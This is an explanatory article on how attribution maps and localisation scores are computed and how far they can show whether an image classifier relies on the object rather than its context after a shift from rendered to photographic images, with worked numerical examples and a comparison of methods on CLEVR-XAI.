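# Checking with attribution maps whether an image classifier uses the object under domain shift

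## Domain shift, attribution maps and the argument that links them

An image classifier is a program, usually a deep neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. Suppose a team trains one on computer renderings of buses, cars, trucks and motorcycles, because rendering software can produce thousands of labelled pictures, and then tests it on photographs of the same kinds of vehicle. The team can measure its accuracy by counting correct answers, but cannot tell from the accuracy whether the classifier relies on, for example, the body of the bus or the road underneath. So the team also computes an attribution map for each photograph. This is an array that assigns each pixel or region a number, called its relevance, that represents its share in the classifier's output. Researchers usually draw the array over the photograph in colour and call it a heatmap or saliency map. If the colour is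 on the bus, the team concludes that the classifier uses the bus itself to recognise it. If more of the colour is on the bus after some retraining, the team may conclude that the retrained classifier copes better with photographs.

Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020) ran nearly this experiment in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on renderings alone, and then again with a technique that also uses photographs. They then compared the two networks' maps on photographs that only the second network classified correctly. The first network classified an aeroplane as a motorcycle, and its map highlighted a metallic surface of the aeroplane. The second network answered correctly, and its map highlighted the wings. Zunino and colleagues interpreted the change as a move towards more discriminative evidence. They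 showed only three photographs, chosen because the answer had changed, so the example illustrates the practice but is not a measurement. How far a map can support such an interpretation depends on how renderings differ from photographs and on how the map is computed.

### Source, target and the shift between them

The source domain is the distribution of images a classifier was trained on, and the target domain is the distribution it has to work on. Domain shift is any difference between the two.

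The renderings in the aeroplane example come from a dataset built to study such a shift. For the source domain of *Syn2Real* (2018), researchers collected 1,907 three-dimensional models in twelve categories and rendered each from twenty camera angles under four directions of light, which gave 152,397 images. They positioned the camera so that the whole object fitted into the frame with a margin. They also rendered a plain grey copy of any model that came with surface textures. The photographs come from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) counts 55,388 of them. Surfaces, lighting, framing and backgrounds can all differ between the two sets. The mix of classes also differs. By the counts in *VisDA* (2017), a paper on a competition that used these images, cars make up 8% of the renderings and 19% of the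 photographs.

Such a shift can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Generate To Adapt* (2017), a ResNet-50 trained only on the renderings labelled 40.2% of the photographs correctly, compared with about 8% for random guessing among the twelve classes. After adaptation it reached 69.5%. These figures are too old to be a good guide to current networks, but they show how much adaptation could improve accuracy when researchers began to inspect maps for this purpose.

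Researchers use several kinds of methods to try to close the gap. Transfer learning is the broadest term and covers any use of what a model learned on one dataset or task to help with another. For example, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, froze seven layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and trained only a new final layer on Caltech-101, a much smaller dataset. With 30 images per class, the network reached 86.5% accuracy, against 46.5% for the same network trained from scratch. Both the images and the labels changed in that experiment, whereas in domain adaptation the labels stay the same. The classifier trains on labelled source images and usually unlabelled target-domain images to improve its performance on the target domain. The technique in the aeroplane example adds a training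 penalty that grows with the statistical distance between the network's internal features for renderings and those for photographs, which pushes the network towards similar features for both.

Adapted classifiers are usually compared with the source-only model, which is trained on the source domain without adaptation. Adaptation does not always improve on this model. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* reports two established methods that did worse than it in some classes. Researchers therefore have good reason to check whether an adapted classifier has learned something useful.

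Domain generalisation trains a model to work on domains from which no training images are available. It originally required several source domains, so that training could favour what those domains had in common. Zunino and colleagues work on the harder version, which has only one source domain.

Context is everything in the image outside the object. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source domain but not in the target domain. Zunino and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which soccer balls nearly always lie on a soccer field, so a classifier can score well by detecting grass but then fails on a ball in the street. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, cite a similar model that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Both of these shortcuts lie in the context, but a shortcut can also lie on the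 object, as may well have been true of the metallic surface that led to an aeroplane being classified as a motorcycle. Context can also be good evidence for the label, as long as it goes with the object in the target domain too.

### How to compute an attribution map

A classifier gives one score for "bus", and an attribution map has to divide that score among thousands of pixels. Wang and colleagues point out that this leaves one equation with as many unknowns as there are pixels, and so infinitely many solutions. Every method adds assumptions to pick one solution. The most consequential assumption is usually the baseline, whatever stands in for the absence of a pixel or region.

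Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion to find out whether a classifier identifies the object or just uses the surrounding context. They slid a grey square across an image, ran the classifier at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. Where the probability drops, the hidden patch mattered, and plotting the drop for every position gives the map. With a picture of a Pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the classifier then answered "tennis ball". The baseline here is the grey of the square. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixels instead of grey, which may give a different map.

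Hiding one patch at a time has a blind spot. If either wheel of a motorcycle is enough for the classifier, hiding one wheel changes nothing, and both wheels end up with zero relevance. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, hides regions in combination. For images, the user first cuts the picture into $M$ superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. The method then runs the classifier on many versions of the picture with some superpixels visible and the rest hidden, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which superpixels were visible. A version with $s$ visible superpixels gets the weight

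$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With ten superpixels, a version that shows only one of them gets 70 times the weight of a version that shows five. This weighting makes the regression coefficients equal to Shapley values, a concept from game theory. The relevance of a superpixel is then the average change in the output when it becomes visible, taken over all the orders in which the superpixels could appear. Each motorcycle wheel now gets half the credit. Fifteen superpixels already allow 32,768 versions, so users work with a sample for finer divisions. The baseline is whatever fills a hidden superpixel. In theory, the method averages over the values that the missing region could have taken, but a common substitute is the average of the neighbouring pixels.

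Occlusion and Kernel SHAP need only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The other methods use its internals.

#### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of learned filters. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called channels. Roughly, each channel records where in the image one learned pattern occurs, and how strongly. The method takes five steps.

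1. Run the image through the network. Keep the channels $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, and the score $y^c$ for the class of interest $c$, say "bus", as it stands before the network converts scores into probabilities.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every channel. The gradient gives the rate at which the "bus" score would change for a tiny increase in the activation of that cell.
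3. Average the gradients within each channel over its $Z$ cells. This yields one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels up cell by cell, and set negative sums to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image by interpolating between cells.

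A toy case with two channels of four cells each shows the arithmetic. The first channel has an activation of 4 in the top left cell and zero elsewhere. Its four gradients are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so its weight is their mean, 0.5. The second channel has activations of 1 and 3 in the bottom row and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −0.2 and −0.6 along the bottom. ReLU removes the negative values and leaves a single bright spot at the top left, so the map does not show that the bottom row counted against the class. The averaging in step 3 also discards where in each channel the gradient was large, which is one reason Grad-CAM can mark regions that the classifier did not use.

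Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. They add that without it the maps spill beyond the desired class and localise it less well. Good localisation was thus one of their aims in designing the method, which matters when someone presents good localisation as a finding about a classifier.

The Grad-CAM map is coarse. For the VGG network it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell spans 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, and a distant car may fit into one or two cells. Grad-CAM doesn't need a baseline image, but zero activation implicitly serves as the baseline because a cell with no activation in any channel gets no relevance.

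#### Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient at the pixel level has a known defect: it vanishes where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, take a function of a single input that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is plainly responsible for the output. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image $x'$, blending it gradually into the actual image $x$, and collecting the gradients along the way:

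$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, which gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. In general, the relevances add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, and they use a black image for object recognition. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is almost zero for dark pixels, so, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes, they never appear on the map. A black tyre, for example, gets almost no relevance however much the classifier depends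 on it.

#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and work backwards. The output neuron begins with a relevance equal to the classifier's score. Each neuron $k$ then hands its relevance $R_k$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, that is, its activation $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ik}$ of the connection:

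$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives, and the total stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels. If a neuron with relevance 6 has two inputs that contributed 3 and −1, they receive 9 and −3. Positive relevance marks evidence for the class and negative relevance marks evidence against it, so any score computed from the map has to deal with both signs. The formula divides by the sum of the contributions and fails when they cancel to zero, so users modify it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) collects the common variants in one rule, with a constant ε that steadies the denominator and a parameter γ that favours positive connections. Bach and colleagues define the method by constraints, which several algorithms with different results can satisfy, so readers can't tell from the name "layer-wise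 relevance propagation" alone which kind of map they are looking at. The user doesn't choose a baseline image. Bach and colleagues treat contributions as relative to a state of maximal uncertainty, where the score is zero, and according to Lundberg and Lee the procedure in effect compares every neuron with an activation of zero.

#### How much a baseline can change

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give an example that can be checked by hand. A model multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, and Integrated Gradients is used to explain its output of 1 at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets a relevance of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what the inputs would otherwise have been. If $x_1$ is a pixel on the bus and $x_2$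 is a pixel of the road, changing only the baseline reduces the bus's share of the map from one half to zero.

### From a map on the object to a claim about transfer

To judge transfer from attribution maps, researchers compute a localisation score instead of inspecting the maps by eye. A localisation score is any number that measures how much a map overlaps the object mask, a binary image that marks the object's pixels. Researchers then compare an adapted classifier's score with the source-only model's score on the same photographs, or one classifier's score on renderings with its score on photographs.

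The reasoning is intuitively appealing, and some results support it. Zunino and colleagues trained a network to tell renderings from photographs and mapped the evidence it used. The maps highlighted the white background in renderings and the busy background in photographs. If the domains differ mostly in their backgrounds, a classifier that ignores backgrounds should lose less accuracy under the shift. At intervals during training, they also checked whether the highest point of the map lay on the object. Where it did not, they multiplied the network's activations by the object mask, so that only those in the object's region passed through. They report better accuracy on six unseen domains, including paintings, sketches and clip art. This supports the idea that pushing a classifier towards the object helps. It is weaker evidence that a researcher can tell how well a finished classifier has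 transferred by scoring its maps.

Written out, that inference needs four premises.

1. The attribution map shows what the classifier used.
2. The localisation score measures the share of the map that lies on the object, and it means the same in both domains.
3. A sound classifier uses the object and not its context.
4. What the classifier uses on the object still identifies the class in the target domain.

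The conclusion is that a higher localisation score on target-domain images signals better transfer.

Each premise makes a separate claim, and the argument needs all of them. Premise 1 concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the classifier actually computed. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) defines a saliency map as depicting the regions that the explanation method determined to be important. The map always depends on the method and its baseline as well as on the network, and premise 1 is that they do not distort the map in any way that matters.

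Premise 2 is about measurement. Suppose the vehicle fills half the frame in the renderings and a tenth of it in the photographs. A map with relevance scattered at random would then score higher on the renderings, and the difference would not come from the classifier. Anyone who compares scores across domains has to assume that such effects are absent or that the score corrects for them.

Premise 3 sets the standard of good behaviour, which Sundararajan and colleagues doubted from the start. They considered judging attribution methods by the percentage of relevance inside hand-drawn boxes around objects, but objected that context may rightly contribute to a prediction. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, Integrated Gradients also marked the leaf. More generally, they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution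 method and artefacts of altering the image. A low localisation score may likewise mean that the classifier relies on a shortcut in the background, that the background is useful evidence, or that the map is wrong.

Premise 4 is the easiest to leave unstated. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. It did well on further pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% on their test set. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps helped to explain a failure to generalise, which is the kind of success that makes the approach attractive. But an object mask drawn around the nurse would have included the face and hair,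 so the biased network could have earned an excellent localisation score. The same problem arises with the metallic aeroplane. The map lay on the aeroplane both before and after adaptation, but the network used a different part of it afterwards.

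## Scoring how much of a map lies on the object

Premise 2 was that a localisation score measures the share of the map that lies on the object. Researchers use several scores for this purpose, and the scores can differ sharply for the same map. A map small enough to check by hand makes it easier to see why. Suppose the image has 4 by 4 pixels and the object fills the block of four pixels at the top left:

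$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 4 & 1\\ 2 & 2 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four object pixels have relevances of 3, 3, 2 and 2. A pixel next to them, perhaps a patch of road beside a bus, has a relevance of 4. Of the other pixels, six have 1 and five have 0. The object covers a quarter of the image, and the relevance adds up to 10 on the object and 10 outside it.

In the formulas below, $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$, $M$ is the object mask, $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask and $N$ is the number in the whole image. The chance level is the average score over random shuffles of the relevances across the image.

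### Peak, mass and rank

The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest relevance. If that pixel lies on the object, the map counts as a hit, and the score for a set of images is the share of hits, from 0 to 1. The example is a miss because its highest relevance, 4, is on the road. A randomly placed peak would hit the object with probability $K/N$, which is 0.25 here. Negative relevance doesn't affect the score as long as some pixel has positive relevance.

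The plain pointing game counts a hit only if the map's peak is inside the object mask. A more lenient version also accepts a peak within a fixed distance of the mask. That distance has to be reported because it changes the chance level. For example, a square object 56 pixels wide covers about 6% of an image 224 pixels wide, but a 15-pixel margin raises the chance of a random hit to over 14%.

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call the pointing game "extremely loose" because one pixel inside the mask is enough for a hit, wherever the rest of the relevance lies. It can also be too strict, as in the example, where the object has four of the five highest relevances but still scores zero.

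Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed two scores that use more of the map. Relevance mass accuracy is the object's share of the total relevance:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p\in M} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Mass accuracy runs from 0 to 1 if no relevance is negative, and its chance level is $K/N$. The example gets 10/20 = 0.50, twice the chance level. Of these scores, mass accuracy is the closest to the literal wording of premise 2, but a few extreme values can dominate it. Changing only the relevance of the pixel on the road, from 4 to 40, would lower mass accuracy to 0.18.

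Relevance rank accuracy ignores the size of the values and uses only their order. Count the pixels in the mask, take the same number of pixels with the highest relevance, and work out what share of them lies on the object:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_{\text{top }K} \cap M|}{K}$$

The four highest relevances in the example are 4, 3, 3 and one of the 2s. Three of them lie on the object, so rank accuracy is 0.75. Raising the 4 to 40 does not change this score. As before, the score ranges from 0 to 1 and its chance level is $K/N$.

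Arras and colleagues consider it an advantage that neither score requires the relevance to match the object's outline. This is clearly true of mass accuracy, because a classifier that recognises a bus by its destination sign alone can score 1. It is less true of rank accuracy. Suppose one object pixel has a relevance of 10, the other three have 0, and three pixels of road have 0.1 each. Mass accuracy is 0.97, but rank accuracy is only 0.25, no better than chance, because the three faint road pixels fill the remaining places in the top four. If they also had 0, the order of the remaining pixels would be undefined and the score would depend on how the software breaks ties. This can easily happen with Grad-CAM, which sets all negative sums to zero. Sometimes a Grad-CAM map is zero everywhere, which leaves mass accuracy undefined too. Arras and colleagues discarded such maps. Anyone comparing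 two domains should at least report how many maps they dropped in each.

### Overlap after thresholding

Intersection over union, or IoU, comes from research on object detection. It first turns the map into a binary region $H$, usually by keeping the pixels above some fraction of the maximum, and then compares this region with the mask:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

Thresholding at half the maximum keeps five pixels in the example, four on the object and one on the road beside it. The intersection has four pixels and the union has five, so IoU is 0.80, the map's best result on any score. Thresholding removes the six faint pixels, which held 30% of all the relevance, and the road pixel, with relevance 4, counts no more than an object pixel with relevance 2.

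IoU depends heavily on the threshold. At 60% of the maximum, only the 4 and the two 3s remain, and IoU falls to 0.40. If the peak on the road rises to 40, a threshold of half the maximum becomes 20, no object pixel reaches it, and IoU is zero.

The chance level is also less simple than for mass and rank. Shuffling the example gives an average IoU of about 0.18. For a large image in which the object covers a share $s$ and the threshold keeps a share $t$ of the pixels, it is approximately

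$$\frac{st}{s+t-st}$$

So the chance level varies with how spread out the map is, even for objects of the same size. Another objection to IoU, from Arras and colleagues, is that it favours maps that cover the whole object, although a classifier may need only part of it. A map with all its relevance on one of the four object pixels has a mass accuracy of 1 but an IoU of 0.25.

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) used IoU to measure how well Grad-CAM maps aligned with objects, but found that the mean relevance of the object's pixels minus the mean relevance of the other pixels was simpler and more useful for finding failures. In the example, this difference is 2.5 − 0.83 = 1.67. Its chance level is zero whatever the size of the object, but it grows in proportion to the map's values, so maps need a common scale first. Sorting images by this difference revealed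 ships that the classifiers recognised partly by water and coasts, and birds that they recognised partly by twigs.

### Negative relevance and the pixel ratio

Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation also produce negative relevance. Suppose the six faint pixels in the example have a relevance of −1 instead of 1. The pointing game, rank accuracy and IoU at half the maximum stay the same, because they depend only on the high values. Mass accuracy, however, becomes an impossible 125%, because the object's relevance is still 10 but the total is now 10 + 4 − 6 = 8.

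Arras and colleagues avoid this by converting every map to non-negative values before scoring it. They tried ten conversions, which also merge the three colour channels of each pixel into one number. The choice matters:

- Keeping only the positive relevance gives a mass accuracy of 10/14 = 0.71.
- Taking absolute values gives 10/20 = 0.50.
- Squaring gives 26/48 = 0.54.

For most methods, squaring gave the highest mass accuracy in their experiments. Squaring treats evidence against the class like evidence for it and amplifies the peaks. For rank accuracy, the best conversion took the largest absolute value among the three channels, so a strongly negative pixel can rank among the top $K$.

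Negative values can also distort IoU. *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* (Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues, 2024) rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, for example by setting its minimum to 0 and its maximum to 1, and then thresholds it at 0.5. If one of the zeros in the original example becomes −4, the halfway point drops from 2 to 0. Fifteen of the sixteen pixels then pass the threshold, and IoU falls from 0.80 to 0.27.

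The pixel ratio is a score for maps with both signs. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, presented 105,500 renderings of German traffic signs with a mask for each, and used the ratio in a robustness analysis. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, used it again to study how correlated backgrounds affect a classifier. Its numerator is the positive relevance inside the mask. They give the denominator in two ways. Their definition divides by the absolute value of the relevance in the whole image, but their explanation of a worked example, with a result of 0.8021, divides by the total positive relevance. With $R_p^+$ for the relevance of a pixel if it is positive and zero otherwise, the two versions are

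$$\frac{\sum_{p\in M} R_p^+}{\sum_p |R_p|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_{p\in M} R_p^+}{\sum_p R_p^+}$$

The second version is mass accuracy restricted to positive relevance. It agrees with the first, absolute version on maps without negative values, but the 4 by 4 map with six pixels at −1 scores 0.50 with the absolute version and 0.71 with the positive one. The positive version reaches 1 whenever all the positive relevance is on the object, while the absolute version also requires that there be no negative relevance anywhere. The absolute version's chance level is the object's area share multiplied by the positive share of the absolute relevance, which for this map is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175.

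This matters when the score is used to compare domains. Suppose 70% of the positive relevance lies on the object both in a rendering and in a photograph. The rendering has no negative relevance, and in the photograph the negative relevance adds up to half as much as the positive. The positive version gives 0.70 for both. The absolute version gives 0.70 for the rendering and 0.70/1.5 = 0.47 for the photograph, although the share of positive relevance on the object is the same. Negative relevance is quite likely to grow relative to positive relevance under domain shift. Kernel SHAP's relevances add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output with everything hidden, so if the classifier becomes less sure of the label, positive and negative relevance have to come closer to cancelling. The absolute version could then make a loss of confidence look like a shift of attention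 to the background.

Neither version penalises negative relevance on the object. If the front of a bus counted strongly against "bus" and a small patch of its roof counted for it, the positive version could still be 1. It would be sensible to report the negative relevance inside the mask separately.

The pixel ratio also depends on the size of the superpixels. Sielemann and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on a 7 by 7 grid, and the mean pixel ratio dropped when they repeated part of the analysis on finer grids. Pixel ratios from different grids are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier and images.

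### Distance from the object

The scores so far don't depend on how far the relevance outside the mask is from the object. In the example, the 4 is directly beside the object. Moving it to the opposite corner of the image would not change the pointing game result, mass accuracy, rank accuracy, IoU or the pixel ratio. But relevance next to the outline may come from a coarse map that spills over the edge, or from a classifier that uses the object's shape, which is only visible against the background. These causes are less likely to explain relevance in a far corner.

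*A Novel Metric for XAI Evaluation Incorporating Pixel Analysis and Distance Measurement* (Stodt, Reich and Clarke, 2023) addresses this with the Explanation Significance Assessment (ESA) and an extension, the Weighted Explanation Significance Assessment (WESA). As the title indicates, the scores combine pixel comparison with distance measurement. They are meant to cover spatial precision, the overlap between the map's focus and the object, and the accuracy of the relevance. Stodt and colleagues demonstrated the scores on medical data and suggest using them in certifying AI systems.

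A simple formula, which is not ESA itself, shows how distance can affect the score. It multiplies each pixel's relevance by its distance from the nearest object pixel, adds up the products and divides by the total relevance. The relevance of 4 contributes 4 × 1/20 = 0.20 where it is now and would contribute 4 × 2.83/20 = 0.57 in the far corner. However, the chance level now depends on the object's position as well as its size, because an object in a corner leaves more of the image far away. The sign problem also remains, because negative relevance far from the object would lower the average distance unless the user removes it first. A study that reports ESA or WESA should therefore state how it handled negative relevance and what score a shuffled map gets with the same masks.

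### Masks for the part that matters

Premise 4 was that the object features the classifier uses still identify the class in the target domain. None of the scores above can be used to test this premise if the mask covers the whole object. Two groups of researchers have tried finer masks.

Tjoa and Guan generated synthetic images of cells in ten classes, with masks that separate the body of each cell from the features that distinguish its class. Three of the classes are rectangular cells that differ only in the colour of their border, so a map that highlights the middle of such a cell is on the object but misses the distinguishing feature. The ideal map has values of 0 for the background, 0.4 for the body and 0.9 for the distinguishing feature, and the score adds bands at −0.4 and −0.9 for negative relevance. Nothing in these images counts against the correct class, so negative relevance is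 an error, but some attribution methods still produced it.

Tursun and colleagues use photographs in which people have outlined the parts of each object. After thresholding the map, they compute the share of each part's pixels that it covers (recall) and the share of the highlighted pixels that lie on the object as a whole (precision). They combine the two into an F1 score for each part, $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}/(\text{precision}+\text{recall})$. If the upper and lower rows of the object in the 4 by 4 map are two parts and the threshold is 60% of the maximum, the upper part has an F1 score of 0.80 and the lower part has 0. IoU for the same region was 0.40, which doesn't show that the lower part was left out. A part score could have detected a shift from the aeroplane's metallic surface to its wings, if someone had outlined the wings. It can't determine which part *should*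 matter, whereas the designers of Tjoa and Guan's synthetic cells decided that in advance.

### CLEVR-XAI: masks with a known answer

All of these scores assume that the relevance belongs on the object. Like Sundararajan and colleagues, Arras and colleagues doubt this for photographs, so they built a dataset in which the location of the evidence is known much better.

CLEVR-XAI consists of questions about rendered scenes. Each scene contains three to ten simple shapes on a plain grey surface, which vary in colour, size, material and position. The network is given a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and chooses one of 28 answers. To make the masks, CLEVR-XAI renders each scene a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for every object, which gives each object's exact outline. Every question also exists as a small program that filters the objects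 step by step until it reaches the answer. Running this program on the description of the scene identifies the relevant object, and its outline becomes the mask.

Each of the 39,761 simple questions has exactly one relevant object. The 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations, and have no single right mask. For a question about objects the same size as a certain brown sphere, the mask could contain only the sphere, the sphere and the objects of that size, or also everything the program searched to find the sphere. Arras and colleagues made a mask for each of these readings, and another of all objects in the scene.

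They trained a Relation Network with four convolutional layers, which answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and compared ten attribution methods on its correct answers. Several methods are variants of the plain gradient. Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes its variance over such copies. Deconvnet and Guided Backprop change how the gradient passes back through the network's ReLU layers, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM. Excitation Backprop has its own row in the results, but it is a particular setting of layer-wise relevance propagation.

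The table gives mean scores for the simple questions. The chance levels follow from the average mask sizes, which are 428 for the target object and 2,654 for all objects, out of 16,384 pixels.

| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, all objects | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
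| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
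| Chance level | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

These figures are best cases, because for each method the researchers chose the variant and the conversion to non-negative values that scored highest on the target-object mask, then reported that score on the same questions. Without this tuning, the results can be much worse. Integrated Gradients scored 0.27 for both mass and rank with a black baseline, which its inventors chose, but 0.71 for mass and 0.53 for rank with a baseline in the average colour of the images. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best with a rule that passes only positive contributions through the hidden layers, and very poorly with the ε rule in every layer.

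Grad-CAM scored poorly, even though researchers often use it to judge classifiers. Arras and colleagues blame its averaging of gradients over each channel. Its coarse grid probably contributes too. The network's layers shrink an image of 128 by 128 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so one cell covers about 330 pixels, while a small target object covers 189 on average. Even a map that highlighted only the correct cell would extend past the object's edge. On targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's scores rose to 0.29 for mass and 0.55 for rank. It may do better still on a bus that fills half the frame, but a distant bus in a street scene is more like the small targets.

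Arras and colleagues argue that the object's mask is the right ground truth because the grey surface is the same in every scene and carries no information. The objects also often overlap, so the network can't easily recognise a shape by the empty space around it. They checked the questions about colour separately, since an object's colour can only be found on the object itself. The scores hardly changed (0.87 instead of 0.85 for layer-wise relevance propagation, for example), so they conclude that the network relies mainly on the target object for the other questions too. They acknowledge that the masks leave out shadows, which could help to identify a shape.

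I find one gap in this argument worth spelling out.

The network has to find the tiny cyan sphere before it can report the material, and it may have to rule out the other objects first. Integrated Gradients assigned 71% of the relevance to the target and 97% to objects of any kind, so about a quarter fell on other objects. It is impossible to tell from the mask whether that quarter is an error in the map or correctly reflects how the network searched.

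The scores also varied with the network's confidence. When the network was almost certain of its answer, the mass accuracy of layer-wise relevance propagation rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Arras and colleagues infer that the score reflects confidence and difficulty as well as the quality of the method. They excluded wrong answers because an accurate map can score badly on them. When asked about a yellow ball, the network once answered "brown", and the maps highlighted a brown cylinder. Every method scored zero on that question, although the maps had probably identified the cause of the mistake. Low confidence and wrong answers are common under domain shift, so both effects will be present in any score on target-domain images.

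CLEVR-XAI is set up so that the network relies on the object, and it uses the score to judge the attribution method. In the transfer check, researchers instead trust the method and use the score to judge the classifier. A good result on CLEVR-XAI is a reason to trust a method, but the mask of a bus in a photograph still isn't ground truth for what the classifier uses.

### Agreement between scores, and vision transformers

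On CLEVR-XAI, mass and rank accuracy largely agree about which methods are best and worst when the mask contains only the target object. They agree less when it contains all objects. SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM both score 0.73 on mass, but on rank SmoothGrad scores 0.34 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.49. Grad-CAM beats only Deconvnet on mass but beats five methods on rank, so a researcher who reports only one score could present it as nearly the worst method or as a middling one. Stassin et al. observe that researchers often test new attribution methods with only a few of the available metrics, and that little quantitative work has examined which metrics are redundant.

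Different scores can be compared by how unusual each result is. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) introduces the Quality Gap Estimate, which estimates how a map's quality compares with that of the other possible maps and works with any underlying metric. The 4 by 4 example is small enough to count these possibilities directly. If the sixteen relevances are shuffled, 2.2% of the arrangements reach a mass accuracy of at least 0.50, 2.7% reach a rank accuracy of at least 0.75, and 0.3% reach an IoU of at least 0.80. The mass score of 0.50 and the rank score of 0.75 are therefore almost equally unusual. Real maps are smoother than shuffled ones, so for photographs this comparison would exaggerate how unusual a good score is. Shifting the whole map to random positions would be a fairer test.

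Attribution methods can disagree more than scores do. Sielemann and colleagues computed the pixel ratio from both Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM for the same traffic-sign classifiers. For two sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained on frontal views with random backgrounds, the attribution method determined which network had the higher ratio. Kernel SHAP gave the larger network a slightly higher ratio than the smaller one (0.66 against 0.64), while Grad-CAM gave it a much lower one (0.55 against 0.82).

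Vision transformers add a further difficulty because they cut the image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. By the last layers, the cell at the position of the bus may contain information from the road, so relevance assigned to that cell may not belong to the pixels beneath it. Deep convolutional networks also mix information across the image, but more gradually.

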